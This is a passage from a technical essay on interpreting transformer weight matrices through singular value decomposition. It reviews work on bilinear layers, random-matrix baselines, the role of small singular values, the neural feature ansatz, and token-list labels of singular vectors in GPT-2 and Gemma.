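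One feature became active on words such as "not" and raised the probability of positive words when the context would otherwise have suggested negative ones. Its two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66, as expected for an AND between negation and negative sentiment. These two terms had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's activation. Pearce and colleagues describe the example as cherry-picked.

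The correlations also depend on the dictionary. In one layer of Pearce and colleagues' largest model, training the autoencoder 16 times longer raised the average correlation for two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15. The decomposition of Q is exact for any u, but whether a few eigenvectors suffice depends strongly on the choice of u. When no output directions are available, they flatten the layer's weights into a matrix with one row per output and take its SVD. On MNIST, the first output direction from this SVD roughly separated digits with a strong vertical line from those with a horizontal one.

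Like the gains of W, the eigenvalues of Q don't reflect how often each direction occurs in the inputs. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero, the variance of xᵀQx is twice the sum of the squared eigenvalues of C^(1/2)QC^(1/2), so ranking by the absolute values of these eigenvalues accounts for the data.

Replacing SwiGLU with bilinear layers raises the loss modestly. In six-layer models trained on the same number of tokens, Pearce and colleagues measured a loss of 1.337 for bilinear layers and 1.321 for SwiGLU. With equal training time, the losses were 1.337 and 1.336. They also converted TinyLlama by gradually removing the nonlinearity from its gates while fine-tuning it on 400 million tokens. The converted model had a loss of 2.217, compared with 2.168 for a copy that received the same fine-tuning but kept the nonlinearity.

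It is less clear whether quadratic approximations can explain models that were not trained as bilinear. Belrose and Rigg's quadratic approximations explain over 95 per cent of the output variance of their MNIST network. But when Whipp added a rank-16 bilinear term to the best linear map of each language-model MLP, the median gain in R² was below 0.01 and the largest was 0.13. The gains did not correlate with how nonlinear the MLP was, even though llama-160m has multiplication built into its MLPs. A higher rank might recover more, but the number of coefficients a full quadratic approximation needs for each output grows with the square of the input width, which takes a lot of memory and compute in a large model.

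### Layer normalisation

In layer normalisation, only the division is nonlinear. Without the learned scale and offset, the operation maps x to

√d Px / ‖Px‖,

where d is the width of the stream and P subtracts the mean (for RMSNorm, P is the identity). The next matrix therefore computes WPx times a single number that depends on the input. For any one input, this number rescales all the gains of WP equally and leaves its singular vectors alone. If we measure C after normalisation, the layer y = Wx is exactly linear in its actual inputs, and the earlier lemmas apply unchanged.

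The rescaling matters when we trace a read direction back to the raw stream, because it makes each measurement depend on the others. In two dimensions, RMSNorm leaves (1, 1) unchanged but maps (7, 1) to (1.4, 0.2). The second measurement falls by 80 per cent, although its raw coordinate is still 1. A component that writes a large vector to the stream can therefore weaken everything that later layers read in other directions.

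The Jacobian of RMSNorm is

(√d/‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²),

which gives zero along x itself, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its normalised version. If x happens to lie along v₁, the SVD of W ranks this direction first, but the Jacobian gives it no effect at all. *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023) meets this problem when it uses a Jacobian to approximate how a model gets from "Miles Davis" to "trumpet". The subject's representation passes through layer normalisation, and so does the final state from which the model predicts the answer, so changes in the scale of one do not carry over to the scale of the other. Holding the divisor fixed shows what the weights read from the stream, while the full Jacobian shows how the output would respond to a small change in it.

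## How closely trained weights line up with their inputs

Lemma 5 gives some reason to expect trained weights to line up with their inputs, since the updates to each row of W are weighted sums of those inputs. But training starts from random weights, and some of that randomness usually remains, so we need to know what the SVD of a purely random matrix looks like before comparing a network's read directions with its data.

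### The random-matrix baseline

Take a large m × n matrix, with m ≤ n, whose entries are independent with mean zero and standard deviation s. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, its singular values ν lie between

ν₋ = s(√n − √m) and ν₊ = s(√n + √m),

with density √((ν₊² − ν²)(ν² − ν₋²)) / (π m s² ν).

For example, the up-projection W_in in BERT's MLPs maps 768 coordinates to 3,072. With s = 0.02, a random matrix of this shape has gains from 0.55 to 1.66, so the largest is three times the smallest even though no direction is meaningful. The gains of a random n × n matrix are even more uneven, running from almost zero to 2s√n, and a tenth of them are below 8 per cent of the largest. An uneven spectrum is therefore not evidence of learning, but gains outside the Marchenko–Pastur range may be.

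Histograms of individual weights are less useful because they can hide a strong learned direction. *Basic facts about language model internals*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, shows that these histograms look nearly Gaussian in GPT-2 and tend to have no outliers. For example, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix of standard normal entries has gains up to about 63. Adding 100uvᵀ, where every entry of u and v is ±1/√1000, changes each weight by only a tenth of a standard deviation, but it raises the top gain to about 110 and gives the top read direction a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with v.

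If the added term's strength is below √1000, or about 32, every gain stays within the Marchenko–Pastur range and the SVD recovers almost nothing of v. So a layer can have learned something even if none of its gains are outliers. The threshold that Saxe and colleagues found for weak categories has the same origin as this one.

Outlying singular values don't guarantee meaningful directions either. If training only made some neurons' weights larger than others', the spectrum would change shape but the read directions would stay random. Signal and noise can also be hard to separate. *Models of Heavy-Tailed Mechanistic Universality* (2025) describes heavy-tailed singular value distributions as common in trained networks, and these fall off gradually, with no clear gap.

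### Comparing read directions with principal components

Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, compared trained singular vectors with random unit vectors, whose entries follow the Porter–Thomas distribution. The comparison suggested a boundary in the spectrum between randomness and learned information. Their filter removed the small singular values and shrank the large ones, because noise inflates large gains. In the example above, a term of strength 100 produced a gain of 110.

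The same three researchers came to a different view of small singular values when they studied transformers in *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024). They examined three pretrained language models: BERT, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B. For each layer, they collected the inputs on text from WikiText or BookCorpus, subtracted the mean, and computed the covariance matrix. Its eigenvectors f₁, f₂, … are the principal components of the inputs. The overlap of a read direction vₖ is its best match among them,

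Oₖ = maxⱼ |vₖᵀfⱼ|.

(Their formula omits the absolute value, but the signs of both vectors are arbitrary.) A random direction would have an overlap of about 0.12 in 768 dimensions and 0.06 in 4,096.

The up-projection in the tenth block of BERT has outliers at both ends of its spectrum, and their read directions have overlaps above 0.5. The overlaps are considerably lower within the Marchenko–Pastur range. An overlap of 0.5 is far above chance, but only a quarter of the read direction's squared length lies along the matching component, which isn't enough to give the two directions the same label.

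The tenth blocks of the other two models show a similar pattern.

| Matrix | Pythia-410M: high overlap at | Llama-3.1-8B: high overlap at |
|---|---|---|
| Query | large gains | large gains |
| Key and value | large gains | both ends |
| Attention output, W_O | neither end | neither end |
| MLP up-projection | both ends | both ends |
| MLP down-projection, W_out | both ends | almost none |

Other blocks differ somewhat. In block 15 of Pythia, the attention-output matrix does overlap with the data at its largest gains, and the down-projection matrix has no overlap at its smallest. In block 5 of Llama, every matrix except attention output has some overlap at its smallest gains.

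Staats and colleagues interpret the attention-output result as a sign that the W_O matrices stay close to their random initialisation. The result is a good reason not to label the singular vectors of W_O on its own. The OV matrix W_O W_V is still not random, because the value matrix W_V has learned structure.

The overlap measure finds the best-matching principal component regardless of how much the inputs vary along it. By Lemma 5, an input direction with almost no energy receives almost no gradient, while weight decay keeps shrinking its gain. It can then end up at the bottom of the spectrum and match a principal component almost perfectly, although the layer has learned nothing about it. High overlap at the bottom of the spectrum could therefore reflect either useful information or a lack of gradient, and only an intervention can distinguish the two.

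### When the overlap appears

Pythia's developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, so Staats and colleagues could follow the overlap over time. There was no overlap at initialisation. After 1,000 updates, the read directions with the largest gains overlapped with the data in every type of matrix. Later, the overlap kept growing in the query, key and value matrices but faded in the attention-output matrix.

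In block 10, overlap at the smallest gains emerged in the down-projection only late in training, when it also rose sharply in the up-projection. The exceptions in block 15 resemble earlier stages of block 10, so some differences between blocks may just reflect how far each one has progressed.

This order broadly fits the linear theory, in which strong modes emerge first. It also means that checking only an early checkpoint, or only the top of the spectrum, would miss the alignment at the bottom.

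*Dispelling the Curse of Singularities* (2026) reports that the ranks of weights and representations collapse together during training, and links this to training instability. Lemma 5 suggests a possible explanation for part of this collapse, since inputs confined to fewer directions produce weight updates confined to the same directions.

### Removing parts of the spectrum

Staats and colleagues tested whether small singular values matter in Pythia. They chose one type of matrix, such as the query matrices, sorted each matrix's singular values into ten equal groups, and set one group to zero in every block. They then measured the increase in perplexity on BookCorpus.

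Removing the largest tenth caused a large increase for every type of matrix. In the query, key and value matrices, removing groups further down the spectrum did less damage. The attention-output matrices were less sensitive overall. But in the MLP's up- and down-projections, removing the smallest tenth did more damage than removing groups from the middle. Directions with almost no input energy can't explain this damage, because removing them would change almost nothing.

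A term with a small gain can matter because dropping it causes a squared error equal to its squared gain times the input energy along its direction, σᵢ²vᵢᵀCvᵢ. In a random matrix with the shape of BERT's up-projection, the smallest squared gain is a ninth of the largest. Dropping the smallest-gain term therefore causes more error than dropping the largest-gain term if its direction has over nine times the input energy. Input energies often differ by far more than that, as Whipp found for GPT-2's second MLP.

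Staats and colleagues add an explanation based on the shape of the matrix. A square matrix starts with many gains near zero, so it passes on almost nothing along those directions. In a rectangular matrix, every gain starts well above zero, and training can lower one to weaken a direction relative to the others, so a small gain may result from training. The later conference version of *Small Singular Values Matter* also proposes a linear random-matrix model in which vectors with smaller singular values can carry more information than those with larger ones.

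Removing small singular values can reduce accuracy more after fine-tuning than before it. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and removed a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix except the embeddings, either before or after fine-tuning. Removing the smallest tenth beforehand left the final accuracy within the error bars of five runs. Removing it afterwards sharply reduced accuracy, and according to the later version of the paper, the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten. Removing the largest tenth after fine-tuning brought accuracy close to random guessing.

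Staats and colleagues use this result to reconcile two earlier studies. Hsu and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned their models before compressing them and found small singular values essential, while Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed them without fine-tuning and saw some improvements. Staats and colleagues conclude that small singular values become important mainly after fine-tuning. But when small singular values are removed before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning can repair the damage or use other directions in their place, so results from this order don't show that they carried nothing. The Pythia experiment, which involved no fine-tuning, suggests that some of them did carry something.

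A layer with a random-looking spectrum can still be necessary. Staats and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-10, each with 512 neurons in each of its first two layers. In one network, they froze those two layers at their random initial values. The fully trained network reached 53.5 per cent accuracy and the frozen one 46 per cent. They then removed singular values from the first two layers of each network until 80 per cent of their sum was gone. The fully trained network still reached 50 per cent, but the frozen one fell to random guessing because its later layers had learned to use details of the random projections.

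The top singular vectors are still the best place to start, because they align with the data first and removing them does the most damage. Sometimes the top vector alone explains a behaviour. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) finds that the leading right singular vector of a matrix approximating a module triggers the unusually long vectors that some tokens have. But it is not safe to inspect only the top few vectors of an MLP matrix and assume that the rest are noise. Ranking the directions by σᵢ²vᵢᵀCvᵢ, or using the data-weighted SVD, identifies the important ones whatever their gains.

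### The neural feature ansatz

We can also compare a layer's weights with the way the whole network responds to its inputs. For a network with one output f(x), the *average gradient outer product* (AGOP) is

A = E[∇f(x) ∇f(x)ᵀ].

For any direction z, zᵀAz is the average squared slope of f along z, so the top eigenvectors of A are the directions in which small input changes affect the output most. If f has several outputs, A is the average of JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian of f.

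The *neural feature ansatz*, proposed by Radhakrishnan and colleagues, is the hypothesis that after training

W₁ᵀW₁ ∝ A^α

for the first weight matrix W₁ and some power α > 0. Since W₁ᵀW₁ = V S² Vᵀ, the read directions of the first layer would then be the eigenvectors of A, in the same order. One could learn which input directions matter to the whole network from its first layer alone. Radhakrishnan and colleagues reported that the ansatz holds approximately in many architectures, including transformers, and proved it with α = 1/2 for balanced linear networks with two layers.

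Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025), in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks*, extend the proof to L layers and find α = 1/L. The two-layer case takes one line. In a linear network the Jacobian is the constant matrix W₂W₁, and balance means that W₂ᵀW₂ = W₁W₁ᵀ, so

A = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀW₂W₁ = W₁ᵀW₁W₁ᵀW₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)².

Each further layer adds another factor of W₁ᵀW₁, so differences in importance between directions look smaller in the first layer than in the whole network. If a balanced three-layer network multiplies one direction by 8 and another by 1, its first layer multiplies them by only 2 and 1.

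Gradient descent with very small steps preserves balance, so the ansatz holds exactly throughout training in such a network. It holds even before training starts, when the network has learned nothing, so the ansatz by itself is not a sign of learning.

For networks that start unbalanced, Tansley and colleagues show that weight decay of strength λ makes the gap between W₁ᵀW₁ and A^(1/L) shrink at least as fast as e^(−2λt/L). They tested this on artificial data with 20 input dimensions, using up to five linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer, and computed A for the linear part only. With a balanced start, α = 1/L gave the best match with or without weight decay. With an unbalanced start, it did so only with strong enough weight decay. Deeper networks took longer to align, and momentum sped up alignment.

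The match is measured by the cosine similarity between the two matrices, which can be high even when their directions agree little. For example, diag(2, 1) and diag(1, 2) have a cosine similarity of 0.8, although their top eigenvectors are at right angles. In one five-layer network, the similarity was already 0.915 before training and rose to 1.000 afterwards. Comparing individual eigenvectors, with an untrained network as the baseline, would be more informative for interpretation.

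### Where the ansatz fails

Nonlinear networks need not satisfy the ansatz, even when they fit the target perfectly. Tansley and colleagues give the example

f(x) = ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂),

with inputs equally likely to fall in each quadrant of the plane. A network with two hidden neurons can compute this function with W₁ = I, so W₁ᵀW₁ is the identity. But the slope along each axis is 1 on half the inputs, and both are 1 on a quarter of them, so

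A = ¼ [[2, 1], [1, 2]].

The top eigenvector of A is (1, 1)/√2, and no positive power of A is proportional to the identity, so the ansatz fails. Adding a third neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), with an output weight of zero, doesn't change the function, but W₁ᵀW₁ becomes [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and the ansatz holds exactly with α = 1. Whether the ansatz holds can therefore depend on a neuron that doesn't affect the network's output.

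A function can also be highly sensitive to a direction that matters little to its output. Another of their examples is f(x) = cos(n²x₁)/n + x₂. With n = 100, the first term never exceeds 0.01 in magnitude, so x₂ alone approximates f very closely. But the average squared slope is about 5,000 along x₁ and 1 along x₂. The top eigenvector of A therefore picks out x₁, along which f has only tiny, rapid oscillations that a person describing the function would ignore.

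Experiments on ordinary ReLU networks offer some encouraging evidence. Tansley and colleagues trained networks of two to five layers on a function that varied along only five of 20 input dimensions. The singular values of the first layer reflected this low-dimensional structure in networks of every depth, more accurately with 8,192 training examples than with 2,048. In this experiment the read directions matched the relevant subspace, which is a weaker result than matching the eigenvectors of A one by one.

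### An objection to the layerwise version

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also applied the ansatz to later layers, with gradients taken with respect to each layer's own input. A short calculation shows that this version may say little about what a layer has learned. Let z = Wx + b be the layer's output before the nonlinearity, and let δ be the gradient of the network's output with respect to z. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀδ, so

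A = E[Wᵀδ δᵀW] = WᵀMW, where M = E[δδᵀ].

If the gradients δ are isotropic, then M = cI and A = cWᵀW, so the ansatz holds with α = 1 for any weight matrix, even a random one. Conversely, if the ansatz holds with α = 1 and the rows of W are linearly independent, the gradients are isotropic. With α = 1, the ansatz therefore describes the gradients at the layer's output, and W appears on both sides only because of the chain rule.

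One reply is that isotropic gradients would themselves be a notable fact about trained networks and would need an explanation. A stronger reply applies when α is less than 1. Suppose the principal directions of the gradients δ are the layer's write directions, with energy mᵢ along uᵢ. Then A has eigenvalues σᵢ²mᵢ, and the ansatz requires

mᵢ ∝ σᵢ^(2/α − 2).

With α = 1/2, mᵢ is proportional to σᵢ², so the rest of the network must be most sensitive to the directions with the largest gains. Random weights in separate layers wouldn't normally satisfy this. In linear networks it follows from balance, but in nonlinear networks it has to be checked by comparing the eigenvectors of M with the write directions of W.

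Tansley and colleagues also mention an alternative by Boix-Adsera and colleagues, who start from the conditions that hold at a minimum of the loss. Lemma 5 leads to a relation of this kind. Let δ now be the gradient of the loss with respect to z, and g = Wᵀδ the gradient that reaches x through this layer. When training with weight decay λ has converged, E[δxᵀ] = −λW. Multiplying by Wᵀ gives λWᵀW = −E[gxᵀ], and therefore

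λσᵢ² = −E[(vᵢᵀg)(vᵢᵀx)].

The right-hand side is the rate at which the loss would fall if we slightly amplified the input component along vᵢ. So at convergence, amplifying a direction with a large gain would still reduce the loss, and only weight decay keeps that gain from growing. Unlike the ansatz, this relation includes the inputs explicitly and doesn't assume that the rest of the network is linear. But it requires training with gradient descent to convergence, and developers generally train large language models with Adam-like optimisers and stop earlier.

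### Singular vectors of column blocks

If the gains of a trained matrix don't reliably rank directions by their effect on real inputs, its top write directions may carry only a modest share of the output. Manvi and Tajreen tested this on all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B in *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, an unreviewed August 2026 preprint from the company Aquin Labs.

They split the columns of a weight matrix into blocks, usually 512 wide, and take the top two singular vectors of each block. For each write direction, they compute the share of the layer's output energy along it for each token, average these shares over 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2, and subtract the share along a random direction to get a score. They compare the average score with that of the same number of singular vectors from the whole matrix.

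| Layer | MLP output: blocks | MLP output: whole matrix | Attention output: blocks | Attention output: whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.126 | 0.012 | 0.192 | 0.080 |
| 6 | 0.107 | 0.016 | 0.346 | 0.097 |
| 12 | 0.122 | 0.015 | 0.202 | 0.090 |
| 18 | 0.172 | 0.016 | 0.383 | 0.102 |
| 25 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.146 | 0.055 |

In four of the five MLP output layers shown, directions from blocks of the weight matrix score roughly seven to eleven times as high as those from the whole matrix. Manvi and Tajreen conclude that a global SVD summarises the matrix poorly for this purpose.

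The comparison favours the blocks, because directions from different blocks don't have to be orthogonal. With the default settings, the MLP output matrix has 18 blocks, which yield 36 directions. The 36 write directions from the whole matrix are orthogonal, so their shares of the output energy can't add up to more than one, and their average can't exceed 1/36, or about 0.028. Directions from different blocks can be nearly identical. If one output direction carried 15 per cent of the energy and every block yielded that direction, the blocks would score 0.15 while describing only one direction. For the attention-output matrix, which yields eight directions, the whole-matrix SVD can't score above 0.125. Every block score in the table exceeds that limit.

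On this reading, the scores understate how well the whole-matrix SVD does. If 36 orthogonal directions average 0.012 to 0.016 each, together they account for roughly 45 to 60 per cent of the MLP's output energy. A fairer test would compare the energy each set of directions captures jointly. Manvi and Tajreen measure joint coverage for the blocks, but compare it only with random directions.

The blocks are also somewhat arbitrary. Reordering an MLP's neurons doesn't change what it computes or the write directions of the whole matrix, but it puts different columns in each block and so changes the blocks' singular vectors. Blocks have a more natural meaning for attention output, because its columns are ordered by head.

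Manvi and Tajreen report that all 182 matrices passed their tests, but they set the pass marks themselves and some are very low. One test adds a write direction to the stream and compares the change in the model's token scores with the change the unembedding matrix predicts. A rank correlation of 0.05 is enough to pass, and the first six layers are exempt. The software also tries several block sizes and keeps the best trial that passes. The raw MLP up-projection and value matrices failed, so Manvi and Tajreen replaced them with maps fitted to the data, using average gate values for the up-projection.

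Manvi and Tajreen compare the blocks with the whole-matrix SVD, high-norm columns and random directions, but they omit the most useful baseline, the principal directions of the layer's output. These capture the most total output energy of any orthogonal set of the same size. Their score weights every token equally, so the directions that maximize it are the principal directions of the outputs after each is rescaled to length one. Without that comparison, the low whole-matrix scores are not evidence that splitting a matrix into blocks works better than accounting for the input statistics.

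## Naming singular vectors in language and vision models

A language model scores the possible next tokens by multiplying the final stream vector by the unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The same multiplication turns any direction u in the residual stream into a list of words:

t = W_U u

holds one score per token, and the highest-scoring tokens serve as a label for u.

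For a write direction u, the scores t predict what happens when a layer adds αu to the stream. If later layers don't react to the change, the model's token scores change by αt divided by the final normalisation's divisor. GPT-2 uses one matrix both to embed and to unembed tokens, so for a read direction v, each score in W_U v is the dot product of v with a token's embedding. The top tokens are the ones that would activate v most strongly if their embeddings reached the layer unchanged.

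Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, extended this kind of projection to all the weight matrices of a transformer, leaving out biases and layer normalisation. They turn a head's OV matrix M into a table W_U M W_Uᵀ, whose entries give the effect of attending to one token on the score of another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens the table has 2.5 billion entries, but the SVD of M splits it into at most 64 readable pieces for a GPT-2 head:

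W_U M W_Uᵀ = Σᵢ σᵢ (W_U uᵢ)(W_U vᵢ)ᵀ.

Each term in the SVD of a head's product W_O W_V pairs a list of tokens that trigger it with a list of tokens it promotes. Dar and colleagues instead split heads into "subheads" that each combine one column of W_O with one row of W_V. Unlike the SVD terms, subheads depend on how training happened to divide the head between W_O and W_V.

Dar and colleagues also tested whether token coordinates carry over between models. They took a model fine-tuned to classify film reviews as positive or negative and used the two models' embedding matrices to translate its weights into a model that had only been pretrained. The resulting model reached 70 per cent accuracy in 30 per cent of cases, without any training. Guessing gives 50 per cent, so the translation can preserve some of the ability to classify reviews, but not reliably.

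The projection assumes that a direction in the middle of the network represents the same words as it does at the output. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, calls this assumption the primary limitation of the approach.

### Token lists from GPT-2

In 2022 Beren Millidge and Sid Black, of Conjecture, combined the SVD with this projection and applied it mainly to GPT-2 medium, which has 24 blocks. Their method has four steps:

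1. Compute the SVD of an OV matrix or of one of the MLP matrices, W_in or W_out.
2. Keep the singular vectors that live in the residual stream. These are the read directions of W_in and the write directions of W_out.
3. Multiply each vector by the unembedding matrix.
4. Read the top tokens, and also the bottom ones, because the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary.

An OV matrix is square, so its left and right singular vectors are both directions in the residual stream. Millidge and Black use only one of the two sets and describe its vectors as directions that the head writes.

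They judged about 70 to 80 per cent of the top 50 singular vectors in the later blocks highly interpretable. Heads often had a broad theme, with each vector covering part of it. In one attention head in block 22, the second vector was about writing, the third and fourth about recordings, the fifth and sixth about newspapers and reading, and the seventh about social media, especially Twitter. In another head, one end of a vector corresponded to words about fire and the other end to words about ice.

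The first vector was usually an exception, with the most frequent tokens in the vocabulary at one end and the least frequent at the other. MLP matrices had less of an overall theme than attention heads, but their vectors stayed readable further down the spectrum, until somewhere before the hundredth. The method did not work on QK matrices.

Readability also declined fairly smoothly from the later blocks to the earlier ones, and by about block 5 most vectors were unreadable. The readable ones in early blocks often concerned punctuation, word endings or fragments of words. Millidge and Black also applied the method to random Gaussian matrices and found no semantic structure.

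### Hand labels and automatic labels

Millidge and Black counted readable directions by going through the first 40 singular vectors of W_in in all 24 blocks, 960 in total. This took about six hours, or 22 seconds per vector. They accepted a vector if roughly 70 to 80 per cent of its top tokens fitted one theme, and rejected vectors that mixed several clear themes. The share they accepted rose almost steadily with depth. Within a matrix, the share was low for the first vector, highest in the middle and lower again towards the end.

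They then automated the task with an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3. They prompted it to name what a list of tokens had in common, or to answer that there was nothing, and then used a second prompt to have it check the answer. They counted a vector as interpretable if both steps agreed, and ran this on the first 30 vectors of every MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, medium and large.

| | Hand labels | GPT-3 labels |
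|---|---|---|
| Matrices | W_in of GPT-2 medium | W_in and W_out of three GPT-2 models |
| By depth | rises almost steadily | rises from about 40–50% to 80–90%, with much noise |
| By position in the spectrum | inverted U | roughly constant at 70–80% |

Millidge and Black call the disagreement in the last row a major inconsistency. One of the examples in their prompt to GPT-3 may explain part of it. The example lists fifteen very common tokens, such as "the", "and" and a comma, and its supposedly correct answer is that most of them are prepositions, although only five are. The first singular vector usually produces this kind of list, so the prompt taught GPT-3 to accept vectors that the human labellers rejected. The checking prompt also allows "most of these words are verbs" as a theme, which is a much looser standard than "fire" or "newspapers".

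The hand labels are also an uncertain standard, since Millidge and Black found many of them debatable and sometimes preferred GPT-3's answer to their own. They also noticed that GPT-3 tended to give themes to token lists that had none, which the second prompt only partly corrected. One could measure this tendency by mixing in token lists from random directions and counting how many GPT-3 labels with a theme. Without that check, I trust the rise with depth, which appeared with both methods, more than any of the percentages.

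### What makes a list readable

The singular vectors of a Gaussian matrix point in uniformly random directions, so comparing against them only rules out the possibility that every direction gives a readable list. Activations in a trained network vary much more along some directions than others, and a direction could be readable just because the activations vary a lot along it.

The unembedding matrix also contributes to the list. If its own SVD is W_U = Σₖ sₖaₖbₖᵀ, then

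W_U u = Σₖ sₖ(bₖᵀu)aₖ,

so every token list is a mixture of the same vectors aₖ, and those with large sₖ count most. If the leading aₖ are readable, then any direction that lies mostly along one of the leading bₖ will have a readable list, whichever layer it came from.

In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) computes this SVD for three recent models and finds that many of the leading aₖ are readable. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first aₖ lists punctuation and common words, and others list software terms, numbers or Chinese characters. In Gemma-2-2B, one lists French plural adjectives and another lists adverbs such as "ironically" and "inevitably". In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several list Korean characters, and most of the rest mix unrelated languages and subjects. None of these lists involves an attention head or MLP matrix.

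Miyashita measures the coherence of a list by the average cosine similarity between the W_U rows of its top 20 tokens. The highest score, 0.88, belongs to Gemma tokens in old English spelling, where a long s looks like an f. Miyashita infers that Gemma's training data contained many old printed books. But the way training treats rare tokens could also produce a high score. The gradient for row j of W_U is

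E[(pⱼ − yⱼ)x],

where x is the normalised final stream vector, pⱼ is the predicted probability of token j, and yⱼ is 1 if token j comes next and 0 otherwise. If token j never comes next, gradient descent always moves its row against a weighted average of the vectors x. Stream vectors have a large common mean, so the rows of all such tokens move in nearly the same direction, whatever the tokens mean. This may also be why frequency is such a prominent axis in Millidge and Black's lists.

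The comparison between base models and their fine-tuned chat versions has a similar problem. Gemma's lists were almost identical in the two versions, but in Qwen some lists of brackets and punctuation became lists of words in several languages. Miyashita attributes this change to fine-tuning, but the published code reads only the positive end of each vector, so a change of sign alone would produce a completely different list. Apart from the first, Qwen's top 20 singular values also differ from their neighbours by less than 3 per cent on average, so a small change in the weights could mix the vectors. Comparing both ends of each vector, and the spans of neighbouring vectors, would show whether fine-tuning reorganised the matrix. Miyashita also reports offensive vocabulary in both versions of Qwen but does not print it.

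A reader of Millidge and Black's post raised a different doubt, based on latent semantic analysis. This old technique for searching documents counts how often each word occurs in each document, gives less weight to common words, and takes the SVD of the resulting table. Its dimensions are often readable too, especially after a further rotation, although it uses no neural network. The reader thought this could mean either that readable singular vectors are poor evidence of semantic processing, or that much of what we call semantic processing is simple statistical association.

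The resemblance to latent semantic analysis is unsurprising. In theory, gradient descent on a linear network puts the singular vectors of the input–output correlations into the weights, so a network that learns to predict words should learn some of the structure that latent semantic analysis finds. Readable singular vectors are good evidence that the network has learned this structure, but weaker evidence that it computes with those particular directions.

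Another reader objected that the head's singular values looked nearly equal in the published plot, which would make the individual vectors arbitrary. Millidge and Black replied that the plot's scale was misleading, and that the 64 non-zero values fall roughly exponentially to about 0.6, with none very close to its neighbour. But if the values start near 10, as they appear to in the first version of the plot, neighbouring values differ by only 4 or 5 per cent on average, so the vectors are still sensitive to fairly small changes in the weights.

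In another reply, they concede that the network might rely on directions that combine several singular vectors, and that their method can't rule this out. The method also can't return more directions than the matrix has dimensions. One could test the first possibility by randomly rotating a head's write directions within the space they span, then labelling the original and rotated directions without knowing which are which. If the rotated directions were just as readable as the originals, the SVD would have found a meaningful subspace but not the right directions within it.

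### From token lists to effects

Millidge and Black also edited the model by subtracting σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ from a weight matrix, which removes one singular direction and leaves the other terms of the SVD unchanged. They tested this on a prompt that strongly suggests the word "fire". Removing the "fire" vector of a head in block 22 lowered the log-probability of "fire" much more than removing other vectors of the same head, while removing the "ice" vector raised it.

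Part of this result follows from the arithmetic. The edit changes the head's output by −σᵢ(vᵢᵀx̄)uᵢ, where x̄ is the attention-weighted average of the head's inputs. Its direct effect on the token scores is therefore a multiple of W_U uᵢ, the same list of scores used to label the direction. At most one block follows block 22, so little could alter this effect. The experiment also shows that the direction was active on the prompt, since otherwise vᵢᵀx̄ would have been close to zero and the edit would have had little effect.

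The edits rarely changed the model's overall behaviour. Millidge and Black think this is because many heads and MLPs perform similar functions, so removing a direction from one leaves the others in place.

They also searched the weights for a concept by converting words into a residual stream vector and looking for singular vectors with a cosine similarity to it above 0.15. A search with a list of fire-related words found the fire vector. But even when they searched with a singular vector's own top tokens, the similarity to that vector was only about 0.5, so a short token list can leave out most of the vector it describes.

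Manvi and Tajreen's steering test checks the lists more directly. The write directions u come from blocks of columns, and the table gives the rank correlation between W_U u and the actual change in Gemma-2-2B's token scores on up to eight short texts.

| Layers | MLP output | Attention output |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | −0.03 to 0.07 | 0.00 to 0.53 |
| 6–8 | 0.07 to 0.52 | 0.29 to 0.51 |
| 9–12 | 0.15 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.55 |
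| 13–17 | 0.14 to 0.35 | 0.25 to 0.51 |
| 18–24 | 0.35 to 0.69 | 0.33 to 0.49 |
| 25 | 0.91 | 0.75 |

In the first six layers, the token list of an MLP direction barely predicts its effect on the output. The high value in the last layer is almost guaranteed, because only the final normalisation and the unembedding come after that MLP. In the layers between, the lists partly predict the effect. The early-layer result fits Millidge and Black's finding that early directions are hard to interpret. It also suggests that an early layer's list may be unreadable because of the projection, and that the direction could still carry information that later layers use.

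None of this shows how much a direction contributes on ordinary text. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) approaches that question in GPT-2 small by learning a mask for a given task that scales each singular value of the attention and MLP matrices up or down. In one task, the model must predict a number larger than an earlier one in the text. The paper includes the biases as an extra dimension, so its OV matrices have rank 65 rather than 64. The mask selects directions by their role in the task, whether or not a person can interpret them.

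In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) also measure the direct causal contribution of each term σuvᵀ of an MLP matrix to a prediction. They call each term a *detector–effector unit*, in which the detector v responds to a pattern in the input and its response sets the strength of the effector u. They report that, across the GPT-2 family, measuring contributions this way identifies the dominant pathways orders of magnitude more efficiently than methods that train a second network.

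For W_out, we can write such a contribution exactly. If h is the vector of neuron activations, unit i adds σᵢ(vᵢᵀh)W_U uᵢ to the token scores, again divided by the final normalisation's divisor. Unlike a token list, this depends on the input. However, vᵢ is a pattern of neuron activations after the nonlinearity, not a direction in the stream. For W_in, vᵢ is a direction in the stream, but uᵢ is a pattern across neurons before the nonlinearity. A unit from either matrix therefore covers only half of the MLP, and its direct contribution excludes its effects through later layers.

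### Convolutional layers

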